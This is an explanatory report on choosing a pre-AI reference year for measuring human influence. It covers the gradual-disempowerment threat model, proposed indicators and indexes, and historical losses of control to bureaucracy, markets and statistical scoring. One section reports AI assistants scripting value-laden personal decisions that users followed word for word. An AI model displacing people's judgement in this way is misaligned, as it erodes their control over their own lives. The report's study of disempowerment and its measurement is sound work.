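# Is there a meaningful pre-AI reference year for human influence?

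## What would a reference year for human influence be used for?

People use a reference year to measure how much something has changed since then. Statistical offices express today's prices as a percentage of prices in a base year, and climate scientists measure warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900. Since 2025 a group of AI researchers has asked for indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which is harder to measure. They expect AI to erode this influence slowly, and measuring the erosion also requires a starting year. Possible starting years are 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins; 2019, the last year before the pandemic; and 2022, which ended with the release of ChatGPT.

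The choice of reference year can determine whether human influence appears to have fallen or risen. Suppose a survey finds this year that 45 per cent of employees have a real say in how they do their work. That is a large loss from a year when the figure was 60, but a modest gain from a year when it was 40. If the year with 60 per cent was long ago, managers, targets and older software may have caused most of the fall, long before offices used language models.

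### The argument that people are losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the worry and gave its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most stories of AI catastrophe involve machines suddenly seizing control, but theirs does not. They argue that companies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions cannot run without them. Firms have to attract workers, governments rely largely on taxes from people's work, and armies need recruits. On their account, the rough fit between institutions and human interests has lasted only because institutions needed people.

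AI could weaken both kinds of steering. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply than people, whether in factory work, management, art or companionship, those who run institutions come under pressure to use them or lose ground to those who do. An institution that needs fewer people has less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that lives on taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses of human influence in one field also spread to others, since companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to shape policy and public opinion. All this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

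Much depends on the claim that being needed protects people better than law or conviction does. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit compares a future AI-run country with today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they depend on few of their citizens for revenue. The comparison has some force, but Norway was a democracy before it found its oil wealth and remains one. Institutions built while people were needed may outlast that need, at least for a time. There is a separate dispute over whether AI is a new kind of threat or a continuation of what bureaucracies and markets had already done.

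The phrase "human influence" covers at least four different things in this argument, and they can move in different directions:

- Individual control is how far a person decides what happens in their own life and work. A nurse who chooses the order of her home visits has more of it than one whose tablet sets the route.
- Distribution of influence is how evenly the power to decide is spread among people. It is wide in a village where any household can block a building plan, and narrow where one landowner can.
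- Collective steering is how far people together can change the course of their institutions. Residents have it if they vote to close a street to cars and the street then closes.
- Reliance on people is how far institutions need human labour, judgement and consent in order to function. A railway relies on its drivers if a strike stops the trains.

Suppose the railway buys driverless trains. Passengers still travel where they like and voters still elect the transport authority, so individual control and collective steering may be as strong as before. But reliance on people has fallen, because drivers can no longer stop the trains by striking. An index that averages the four would show a small dip without showing which one had changed.

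### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues list measures for the economy, culture and politics. For each measure, the table also gives the sense of influence it mostly bears on and what a search for a pre-AI value would find. Those two columns are this report's interpretation of the list.

| Field | Indicator | Sense of influence | Value before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share: the part of national income that goes to workers | Reliance on people | Long series |
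| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Reliance on people | About zero |
| Economy | Amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision | Individual control, collective steering | About zero |
| Economy | Division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Distribution of influence | Hard to define |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly made | Reliance on people | About zero |
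| Culture | Number and depth of personal relationships between people and AI | Individual control | About zero |
| Culture | Changes in how culture passes from person to person | Collective steering | No agreed series |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it | Collective steering | Long record of statutes |
| Politics | Role of AI in courts, policy-making and security services | Reliance on people | About zero |
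| Politics | How well ordinary democratic means still change outcomes | Collective steering | Expert ratings and surveys |

Half of these measures start near zero whether the reference year is 2012 or 2019. For example, AI wrote almost none of the bestselling novels in either year. These starting values depend on what counts as AI, since older software that applied fixed rules was already making some company and government decisions. The choice of year matters more for the other half, such as the labour share and the complexity of laws, which had been changing for decades for other reasons.

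Yet the measures that have a natural zero are the hardest to interpret, because they count how much people use AI, and using AI can give a person more influence or less. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, makes this objection using the example of programming. If AI wrote everybody's code, programmers would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would welcome the change. The same objection applies to *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects figures on AI's part in important social functions, and to the suggestion in the CBS News report that a first step is to record how much work people hand over to AI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, concedes that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment".

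The forum post also suggests remedies. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given trade, or ask them directly whether they feel less in charge. They could test whether people can predict what a system will do, on the theory that an artist who realises a particular vision has more power than one who picks from a machine's output. Or they could insert bad decisions among those a human overseer reviews and count how many are approved, which would expose rubber-stamping. One reader replied that planted errors catch only the failures the testers thought of, and miss overseers who notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability. That seems right, but the test is still worth running alongside others.

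The remedies are new measurements, which is a problem for a reference year because nobody can go back to 2012 to plant errors in front of a benefits officer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, has the same limitation. It covers individual control, and its findings include assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appear to have followed word for word. In the feedback that users sent in, conversations with the potential to disempower grew more common over time, for reasons that remain uncertain. But these records cannot predate the assistants, and they don't show how often people used to follow a parent, a priest or an advice column to the letter. So the measures that best separate good use from bad tend to lack historical data, and AI is hardest to pick out in the measures with long records,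 such as the labour share.

Kulveit and colleagues admit the more basic problem that "we lack external reference points" for judging how well a civilisation serves its members. There is no second civilisation without AI to compare with ours, so the past is the obvious substitute.

### What the year would do

People could want a past year for three purposes, and the purposes make different demands on it.

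The simplest is to have a zero point for measuring change. Strictly, anyone who wants to know what AI has done to human influence would compare today's world with today's world minus AI. At the scale of one person that comparison can at least go into a formula. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who takes advice from an AI system and defines the person's disempowerment at time $t$ as

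$$Dis_t = V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V^{beh}_t]$$

Here $x_0$ is the person's starting situation and $u_0$ represents their original goals. The first term is how well the person could do, by those goals, with no adviser. The second is how well they can expect to do, by the same goals, after following the conversation up to time $t$. A positive result is a loss. The comparison is with the same person without the AI, so it doesn't involve a calendar year. Holding the original goals fixed prevents the adviser from looking good merely by changing what the person wants, though the model leaves out cases in which the adviser does change the person's goals. Nobody can compute the first term for a whole society, because nobody can observe the present without AI. A past year is used as a substitute, but it is a poor one if much besides AI has changed since then.

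A reference year could also be used to set alarm thresholds. Suppose an indicator stood at 60 in one year, 54 some years later and 52 today, and an agency investigates any fall of 10 per cent. If the agency measures from 60, the fall is 13 per cent and it investigates. If it measures from 54, the fall is under 4 per cent and it does not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before the worst effects arrive, but the results of any such method would also depend on where the series begins. Kulveit and colleagues ask for a different sort of threshold, the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Because a tipping point is a level at which recovery fails, measuring the change since 2012 or 2019 would reveal it only by chance.

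Some warning signs may not need a reference year. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research institute RAND, who has modelled how AI could erode human agency, says that the trend over time matters most. The signs he would watch include how often people override AI recommendations and how wide a range of decisions an AI system has authority over. An override rate that falls from year to year is a warning whatever the rate was in 2012, though it may also mean that the recommendations have improved, which is the forum post's objection.

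A reference year could also define what to restore if people lose influence and want it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only when humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. They point out that delegating decisions does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their list suggests that the thing to restore is mostly collective control over civilisation's course. Humanity could have had that control in a year when most people had little say over their own working day.

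### Four tests, and a year that fails each

A good reference year has to come before AI affected the indicator. The year 2025 is clearly too late, since *Who's in Charge?* reports more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone that year. Earlier years are harder to judge because AI sorted search results and news feeds well before it wrote essays.

The year also has to have data. Economists have reconstructed some incomes from around 1850, but nobody surveyed employees then about their say at work, and their answers can't be reconstructed. The two requirements conflict because an earlier year is more certain to be free of AI but has poorer data.

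The reference year should be an ordinary one. In 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders, and individual control fell steeply for reasons unrelated to AI. An indicator that started that year would show people gaining influence for several years afterwards, regardless of AI's effect.

Finally, anyone who uses a reference year has to state how much influence people had in it. Switzerland in 1965 was ordinary, well documented and long before AI had an effect. But an index that set Swiss collective steering in that year at 100 would not show that women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. The year meets this requirement once its users state that fact. They can perhaps leave it out when measuring change, since a fall from 100 to 90 is a fall either way, but not when they use the year as a target for restoration.

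### The planned index

The project most likely to need a reference year is the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud described it in an interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said that Kulveit, Deger Turan and others were building it. Turan also co-wrote the original paper and runs Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The idea was to turn the claim that humans will lose control into concrete questions, so that experts and proven forecasters could express disagreement as probabilities instead of writing their own papers.

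He acknowledged that somebody first has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. He had proposed the rate of sexually transmitted disease as an indicator, because a collapse might mean people had withdrawn into solitary virtual lives, but noted that it could equally mean a breakthrough in public health. He also expects people to fight over the measures. If the index tracks the share of national income that goes to humans, for example, part-machine beings will have a strong motive to get themselves classed as human.

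Duvenaud named no reference year, and the index does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, on readiness for human-level AI by 2030 and on threats to American democracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the democracy index pooled 153 forecasting questions and rose whenever forecasters raised their probabilities. An index like that records what people expect, and its natural starting point is the day it opens. If the new index takes the same form, it may never need a past reference year. It could show that forecasters had grown more worried since 2026, but not how much influence people had already lost by then.

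The other published designs leave the reference year open too. Kulveit and colleagues choose no year for their list of indicators. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite measure of how power shifts among the groups that build, govern and live with AI, so it would measure the distribution of influence. The paper follows the OECD's ten-step handbook for building indexes but takes only the first step, the theoretical framework. Index-makers decide what to scale each figure against in the fifth step, normalisation, and Kim and colleagues would leave the final design to rounds of consultation with AI researchers, companies, policymakers and civil society.

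## How much control had people lost to bureaucracies and markets?

In any year the index-makers might choose, people already lived under institutions that decided much for them. A tax office assessed them by rules they had never seen, and a fall in the price of coal could close the mine that employed them. The German sociologist Max Weber and the economic historian Karl Polanyi thought people had lost a lot of control to such institutions. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought markets let people act on their own knowledge better than any alternative, and the political scientist Michael Lipsky found that junior officials decide much of what a government actually does. These writers often had different kinds of influence in mind, so several of them can be right at once.

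### Office, file and general rule

Weber's account of bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for comparing real cases. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021), his wife Marianne published it in 1921/22, after his death. In the bureaucracy Weber describes in *Economy and Society*, laws or regulations give each office a fixed set of duties and limit what its holder may order people to do. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials are trained specialists with a salary and a career. They work from written files, keep the office's money apart from their own, and decide by general rules that anyone with the training can learn. Weber meant the model to describe large companies and political parties as well as the state.

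General rules take decisions away from individuals. Suppose a widow asks for help with her rent. Under the older system that Weber calls patrimonial, a lord grants favours person by person, so she can plead with him, and he can turn her away because he dislikes her family. A modern official checks whether the regulations cover her case. Pleading achieves little, because a good official keeps sympathy and dislike out of the decision. The widow has lost a way of influencing the outcome, but she no longer depends on one man's mood.

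The individual official does not gain the control that people lose to a bureaucracy. Weber writes that most officials are small cogs in a mechanism that only those at the very top can start or stop. Even those at the top are not fully in charge, because politicians are amateurs compared with trained officials. Weber thought this held for a king, an elected president, a parliament, and even a people with the power to call referendums. Officials also increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. So on his account, bureaucracy weakens collective as well as individual control.

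Weber ranked an established bureaucracy among the social structures "hardest to destroy". The people it governs cannot replace it because they lack the training, and if it stops working the result is chaos. Its officials depend on it for their living, so they share an interest in keeping it going. Some anarchists hoped to end domination by destroying the public records, but Weber replied that the habit of following rules would survive without them. A bureaucracy also works for anyone who captures it, so an occupying army need only replace the top officials. Bismarck had made his fellow ministers wholly dependent on him, and was surprised to see them carry on undisturbed after he resigned.

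None of this gives a date for the loss. Weber's examples of bureaucracy include Egypt under the New Kingdom, imperial China and the Catholic Church, and he thought that England in his own day was still only partly bureaucratic. He also declined to say that the power of officials was growing. He conceded that modern states could not do without officials, but slave economies could not do without slaves either, and the slaves had no power. This counts against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people because they need them. They could answer that slaveholders needed only labour, while modern states also need consent. Still, the example shows that a system can rely heavily on people who have almost no individual control.

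### Labour for sale

Polanyi dated the loss of control to markets much more precisely. In *The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities*, a chapter of *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argues that markets were a minor part of economic life until about 1800. Guilds and towns set wages, the number of apprentices and the terms between master and journeyman. In England, the Statute of Artificers of 1563 and the Poor Law of 1601 extended such regulation to the whole country. France abolished its guilds in 1790, and Parliament repealed the Statute in 1813–14 and the old Poor Law in 1834.

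His explanation starts with machinery. While tools were cheap, a merchant could send wool to cottagers to spin and weave, and lose little if trade turned bad. Elaborate machines tied up money for years, and an owner would take that risk only with a secure supply of labour, land and credit. In a commercial society, that meant all three had to be always for sale. Polanyi defines a commodity as something produced for sale, and because nobody produces human beings for sale, he calls labour a "fictitious" commodity. Treating it as a commodity still affects people, because an employer who moves a worker's labour about or leaves it idle does the same to the worker.

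Individual freedom was limited in this older world. Guild rules kept people out of trades, and many English people worked for wages long before 1813. Polanyi notes that cottagers suffered most when the merchant's wool ran short. The repeals of 1813 to 1834 mainly reduced collective control, since towns and the Crown could no longer set the terms on which people worked. Some of that power later returned. Polanyi describes a nineteenth-century "double movement" in which markets for goods spread across the world while new laws and institutions restricted the markets for labour, land and money.

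Competition also limits the people who appear to be in charge. Hayek (1945), a defender of markets, observes in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that keeping costs down in a competitive industry is a constant struggle that takes up much of a manager's energy, and that an inefficient manager easily loses the margin on which profit depends. A mill owner who wants to shorten the working day may be unable to do it alone, because rivals with longer hours will undersell him. This might happen even if every owner in the trade preferred the shorter day. A law that binds them all can give them collectively some of the control that each owner lacks.

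### Owners who do not control

Even the owners of a large company may not control it. Gardiner Means, an economist at Columbia University, measured this for the 200 largest American non-financial corporations at the end of 1929. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) defined control as the actual power to choose the board of directors and sorted the companies by who held it. Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the finding famous in a 1932 book.

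| Who held control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| A small owner, through a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| A minority of shareholders | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| A private owner of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | Negligible |

Managers gained control because shares were so widely spread. The twenty largest shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad together held 2.7 per cent of its stock. A small shareholder could ignore the annual vote, attend and make no difference, or sign the vote over to a committee that the managers had picked. In practice, managers therefore chose their own successors. Means's closest parallel was the pope, who appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope. Shareholders did sometimes revolt, as in 1929, when those of the Childs restaurant chain threw out its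 management.

The most common legal device was the pyramid. If someone owns just over half of one company, and that company owns just over half of another, they control the second with about a quarter of its capital. Each further layer halves that share. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railroads with assets of over two billion dollars by investing less than twenty million.

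Means warned that his classification of companies contained a good deal of error. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of them and relied on press reports and Wall Street gossip for many others. Later historians have also questioned his account. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of their work, accepts that ownership varied from company to company but still treats the separation of ownership and control as the right starting point for studying American firms.

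The size of the firms matters more for human influence than the type of control. When power passes from an owner like Henry Ford to a board of directors, the number of people who decide hardly changes. But the 200 companies held about 47.7 per cent of the wealth of all non-financial corporations, up from 44.0 per cent two years earlier, so a few hundred boards were making decisions for nearly half of it. Means compared the shift in control from owners to boards to the arrival of factories, which had already taken control of the work from the workers. He had no comparable figures for 1880 or 1900, so his data don't show how much control owners had once had.

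### A century of fewer people working for themselves

The share of people who work for themselves is the longest numerical record of individual control at work. A self-employed carpenter, unlike most employed ones, decides which jobs to take and when to stop for the day. In the United States the share fell for more than a century. Blau (1987) found that outside farming the decline reversed in the early 1970s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Self-employment rates, 1948-2003* (2004) describes a steady fall, from 18.5 per cent of all workers in 1948 to 7.5 per cent in 2003. The accounts differ partly because Blau leaves out agriculture, where the number of independent farmers kept shrinking.

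*Trends in Self-Employment Among White and Black Men* (1999), which uses census records from 1910 to 1990, shows that self-employment among white men fell within industries, so a man in the same line of business became more likely to work for someone else. Movement between industries slightly raised self-employment, so the fall did not come from men leaving trades full of small businesses for trades full of large ones. Researchers disagree about why the fall stopped. Blau attributed it partly to changes in tax rates and social-security pensions, but the 1999 study found that neither explains the upturn.

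The self-employment rate can change a great deal with the definition used. The usual official rate leaves out people who have incorporated their businesses, because they are legally employees of their own companies. Hipple (2010), in *Self-employment in the United States*, includes them and finds 15.3 million self-employed people in 2009, or about one worker in nine. The wider definition accounts for the apparent rise of nearly half from the 7.5 per cent of 2003. An index built from the series has to use one definition throughout.

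The nineteenth-century figures have a worse problem. The American census first asked about occupations in 1850, and then asked only free males aged 15 and over. It added free women in 1860 and most black Americans in 1870, after emancipation. A rate for 1850 therefore leaves out about 3.2 million enslaved people, who had less control over their work than anyone. Including them would lower the starting rate and make the later fall smaller. The early rate also mostly describes men, because only 19 per cent of women of working age were in the labour force in 1900, against 60 per cent in 1999. Many wives and children worked unpaid on the family farm, so a farmer's independence could depend on the labour of people who took his orders. *Self-employed persons, unpaid family workers, and domestic service employees by industry*, Carter and Sutch's historical table for 1900 to 1960, lists these unpaid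 workers separately from the self-employed.

Self-employed people can also be independent in name only. Polanyi's cottagers often owned their looms and worked at home, but the merchant who supplied the wool and bought the cloth decided how much they produced. A courier with one customer is in much the same position today. The series is good evidence that more people came to have an employer, but weaker evidence of how much they could decide before that.

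### What prices leave to the individual

Hayek compared markets with central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who know, for example, of an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Much of this knowledge never gets into the statistics a central board would use, because statisticians have to combine things that differ in place and quality. He concluded that decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot".

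He also needs to know something of what is happening elsewhere, and he can learn just enough from prices. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and a manufacturer who has heard of neither event uses less of it or switches to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises, and its users economise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order. Each of them chooses how to adjust, which they could not do if a planning office set quotas, so individuals have more control than they would under central planning.

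Hayek admits that people guided by prices usually don't know why they have to do what they do. He does not count this as a loss, because he wants to extend what people can achieve together beyond what any one mind can control. So he and Polanyi roughly agree that nobody decides what a market economy as a whole will do, but they disagree about whether anybody should. The laws of Polanyi's double movement suggest that people can steer part of an economy without a board that plans all of it. A limit on working hours, for example, binds every employer but still leaves the price of tin to the market, and Hayek's argument against a single plan does not rule out such a limit.

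Hayek's argument leaves out how influence is distributed. Prices respond to what people can pay, so a hungry family with no money has no effect on the price of bread. His argument also applies to fewer people as firms grow, because people inside a company mostly follow instructions. Weber thought the largest capitalist enterprises were unequalled examples of strict bureaucracy. The long fall in self-employment therefore moved many people from responding to prices as they saw fit, as Hayek describes, to following instructions in the kind of bureaucracy Weber describes.

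### The official at the counter

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gives reasons to doubt Weber's model of the official as something like a machine part. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public in person and have wide discretion over benefits and punishments. Because their rules leave much open and they never have enough time, they develop routines, and together these routines become the policy that people actually experience. For example, a legislature may promise every child individual attention, but a teacher with a large class develops routines for managing the whole group.

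This discretion keeps institutions dependent on human judgement, which is one part of reliance on people. In 1980 Lipsky doubted that society would hand decisions about people to machines and "programmed formats", though governments were already starting to computerise their offices. His evidence suggests that clients have less control than the workers do. Most people have to accept the local police and courts, and poor people have to accept the local welfare office too. Clients who demand their rights risk annoying the worker who decides their case, but they may be neglected if they wait quietly. Discretion also allows the favouritism that Weber's rules are meant to prevent.

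Officials may since have lost some of this freedom. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* reports that some commentators think procedures, budgets and surveillance have left front-line workers with no discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, by Evans and Harris, disputes this for social work, as its title indicates. The disagreement matters for choosing a reference year because written rules do not show how much officials decided for themselves in 2012 or 1980.

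### Rights to a hearing and to reasons

Bureaucracy also gave the people it governed a kind of control that a lord's subjects lacked. In Weber's account, a hierarchy of offices lets people appeal from a lower office to a higher one by a fixed procedure. Every official act also has, in principle, a reason that others can debate, either a rule that covers the case or a weighing of ends and means. A widow who cannot plead with an official can therefore still argue that he has misread the regulation. Weber traced this partly to democratic movements, which demanded equality before the law and protection from arbitrary treatment.

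Lawmakers and judges later turned that possibility into enforceable rights. In Britain, the Tribunals and Inquiries Act of 1958 required many tribunals, and ministers after certain inquiries, to give reasons when asked. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials could not cut off people's welfare payments without a hearing first. Officials had to give recipients notice and reasons, let them answer in person and question witnesses against them, and name the evidence behind the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, the Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing.

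These rights give people back control over their own cases, but not over the rules. A claimant can use a hearing to show that her income is below the limit, but not to raise the limit. Lipsky's account of clients who fear annoying the staff suggests that some people with a good case never ask for a hearing. Weber had a broader doubt, that people without property want officials to make their lives more equal, which impartial rules don't do. Even so, a welfare claimant in New York had more say over the decision in 1971 than in 1969, so people's control did not simply decline.

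### Which kinds of influence fell

American men lost individual control at work for most of the century before 1970, as far as self-employment can measure it. Self-employment is a poor guide for women, since many who took paid work had previously worked unpaid under a husband or father. For black Americans, any series that begins before emancipation must show a large gain in control. Individuals also gained control in their dealings with the state from the middle of the twentieth century, as rights to hearings and to reasons for official decisions spread, but it is unclear how much.

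Bureaucracies and markets probably came to rely more on people as they expanded. Weber described a body of officials that had grown to millions, Polanyi's factory owners needed a secure supply of workers, and Lipsky's schools and police forces could not run without the judgement of their staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce this reliance instead.

We can't judge whether influence became more or less evenly distributed overall. Power over American industry was concentrated in a few hundred boards by 1929, while the vote was spreading to people who had never had it, and there is no common unit for comparing the two changes. It is just as uncertain whether people gained or lost collective control. English towns lost their power over wages, but governments gained trained staffs who could collect an income tax or pay a pension, which lets voters do more together if they can control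 the staff. Weber thought this had to be settled country by country.

Of the four, individual control at work declined most clearly, but the timing of that decline is a problem for the candidate years. Outside farming, American self-employment stopped falling about forty years before 2012, so an index that starts in 2012 would miss most of the decline.

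## What did statistical scoring take out of human judgement?

In the 1970s, as the long fall in American self-employment ended, many people who made decisions about others for a living began to lose some of their discretion. Lipsky's officials had discretion because somebody had to judge each case. Statistical scoring replaces part of that judgement with a points table or formula based on the recorded outcomes of similar people. This doesn't require a computer, and for decades clerks did the sums by hand.

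### How a score works

In an invented example, a lender has files on 1,000 old loans, 200 of which ended in default. Clerks compare the default rates of borrowers with and without a certain trait. Ten per cent of homeowners defaulted, compared with 25 per cent of other borrowers. The lender awards one point for each percentage point of difference, so owning a home is worth 15 points.

| Trait | Default rate with it | Default rate without it | Points |
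|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in two years | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Owns a home | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Three years or more in the same job | 12% | 24% | 12 |
| Has savings | 14% | 22% | 8 |

The lender also needs a cut-off. If it earns $100 on a good loan and loses $900 on a bad one, it breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults. If past borrowers with 36 points or more defaulted less often than that, and the others more often, the lender accepts anyone with at least 36 points.

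Ana and Ben both apply for a loan. Ana rents a flat and started her job in the spring, but she has savings and has paid every bill on time. She scores 30 + 8 = 38 and gets the loan. Ben owns his home, has worked for one firm for ten years and has savings, but he missed a payment last year while he was in hospital. He scores 15 + 12 + 8 = 35 and is turned down. A loan officer might easily have made the opposite decisions, because Ben could have explained that he was in hospital, and the officer might have disliked lending to a young woman in a rented flat. Scoring takes away Ben's chance to explain himself, but it also protects Ana from the officer's opinion of her.

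Statisticians who build real scorecards adjust the points because traits overlap. Homeowners tend to stay in their jobs, for example, so this simple table counts some of the same thing twice. It is harder to fix the fact that the files cover only people whom earlier loan officers accepted. If those officers turned away most renters, the lender knows little about how renters repay. People still choose which traits to record, what counts as failure and where to put the cut-off. Far fewer people make these choices than once decided on loans at the counter, so scoring also leaves fewer people with influence over lending.

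### Life insurance and parole

Life insurers were early users of such methods. From 1762 the Society for Equitable Assurances in London set its premiums by age, using records of deaths. In the early twentieth century New York Life developed a points system in which an average applicant scored 100. Clerks added or subtracted points for things like build, occupation and family history, so they could rate many applicants whom the company's doctors would otherwise have judged individually.

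Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, had insurance in mind when he proposed a similar table for parole in 1928. The Illinois parole system was corrupt and often careless at the time. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, describe how inmates killed a deputy warden during an escape in 1926, and how police then found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, reports that the board skipped some cases and spent only two or three minutes with the prisoner in others. Researchers found signs in many files that a lawyer or prominent politician had intervened.

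Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons, comparing 21 facts about each man with whether he later broke parole. A man received one point for each fact about him that was linked to a lower than average rate of parole violation. Only 1.5 per cent of those with 16 to 21 points broke parole, against 76 per cent of those with 2 to 4 points. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested it on the same men he had used to develop it. Illinois began using the method in 1932–33 and hired sociologists and actuaries to write a prediction for each candidate, but the board still made the decision. By 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction for parole.

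Burgess's table contained prejudices of its own. He sorted men into social types such as "hobo", "gangster" and "farm boy", and included their fathers' nationality as a factor. Stevenson and Cox trace many of these categories to eugenics, the movement that blamed crime largely on inherited inferiority, and note that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. In a 1931 version by his former assistant Clark Tibbitts, being black counted against a prisoner.

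Prisoners also had little power to improve their scores. They could not change their father's nationality, which counted towards the score, and the only item about their conduct in prison was their record of punishments. By contrast, the chairman of the expanded Illinois board said that its members considered whether a man had learned a trade or gone to school in prison, and usually talked to him three or four times. Members may not always have done this, but a prisoner could at least try to impress them. How much control a score leaves people therefore depends partly on which traits it includes.

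### The formula and the expert

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether experts predicted behaviour better than formulas. He called a prediction statistical if someone combined the facts mechanically to get a probability from past cases, and clinical if an experienced person weighed up the facts. In all but one of the twenty or so studies he found, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. William Grove and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2000 after reviewing 136 studies.

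Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might give a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, experts who can overrule a formula often do so without such a decisive fact, and their predictions get worse.

The United States Board of Parole allowed for exceptions when it adopted its own points table, the Salient Factor Score. Hoffman and Beck (1974) explain how they built it in *Parole Decision-Making*. They began with 66 items about 902 people released from federal prisons in 1970 and kept nine of the items, including past convictions, recent employment and plans to live with a spouse or children. They left out some items that predicted failure, such as arrests without a conviction, because using them against an individual seemed unethical. They tested the score on 1,581 other people released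 that year. A favourable outcome meant two years with no new sentence of sixty days or more, no return to prison for breaking parole rules and no outstanding warrant for absconding.

| Score | Band | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Poor | 55% |
| 4–5 | Fair | 68% |
| 6–8 | Good | 79% |
| 9–11 | Very good | 91% |

The score clearly separates the groups, but more than half of the people in the worst band succeeded, so a board that refused to release any of them would have been wrong about most of them. Hoffman and Beck acknowledge that such a table predicts for groups and not for individuals, and compare it to a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain, which helps in deciding whether to take an umbrella. They recommend it because a board that makes thousands of decisions will make fewer mistakes overall. That is a good reason for the board to use the score, but it doesn't help a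 prisoner whose case is one of the mistakes.

The board used the score across the country from November 1973. Examiners could still replace it with their own clinical judgement, but they had to give written reasons, so clinical judgement became the exception.

### Tables for parole and sentencing

Dawson (1966) wrote in *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole* that parole lay almost entirely within the board's discretion. Soon afterwards, critics complained that this discretion led to very different prison terms for similar people. According to the United States Parole Commission's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003), the board began a trial in October 1972 that came to include explicit guidelines, written reasons and a way to appeal. Congress required all three in 1976. The guidelines set the usual time in prison by combining the four bands above with six grades of offence. These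 changes reduced examiners' discretion and gave prisoners reasons that they could dispute.

Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from 1 November 1987 and told judges to use a sentencing table, which set a range of prison terms based on 43 levels of offence and the defendant's criminal history category. The top of each range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever was greater. Judges could not ordinarily depart from the range because of a defendant's youth, education, family ties or deprived childhood.

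The sentencing table was only partly statistical. Harcourt explains that the commission that wrote it estimated average past sentences from detailed records of about 10,500 cases. It then deliberately raised the sentences for violent and drug crimes. This was direct collective steering, because a handful of officials appointed under an Act of Congress could change sentencing in every federal court. Many states made similar changes. By 1996 fifteen jurisdictions had sentencing guidelines, and all had laws setting minimum sentences for some crimes.

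Some of the judges' discretion passed to prosecutors, who choose the charge and can bargain over it. Plea deals settled 88 per cent of federal cases in 1990. Harcourt cites research in three federal districts which found that lawyers may have used such deals to get around the guidelines, at rates from about 6 per cent to 25 per cent or more. The Supreme Court gave judges back much of their freedom in 2005, when it ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were only advisory.

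### Credit scores

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956 and, according to the company history *Fair, Isaac and Company*, introduced their first credit-scoring system in 1958. Poon (2007) notes in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* that early scorecards were sheets of cardboard. For three decades, Fair Isaac mostly built scorecards for individual lenders, using each lender's own records. Someone who failed one lender's scorecard could try another lender, which might score them differently or not use a scorecard.

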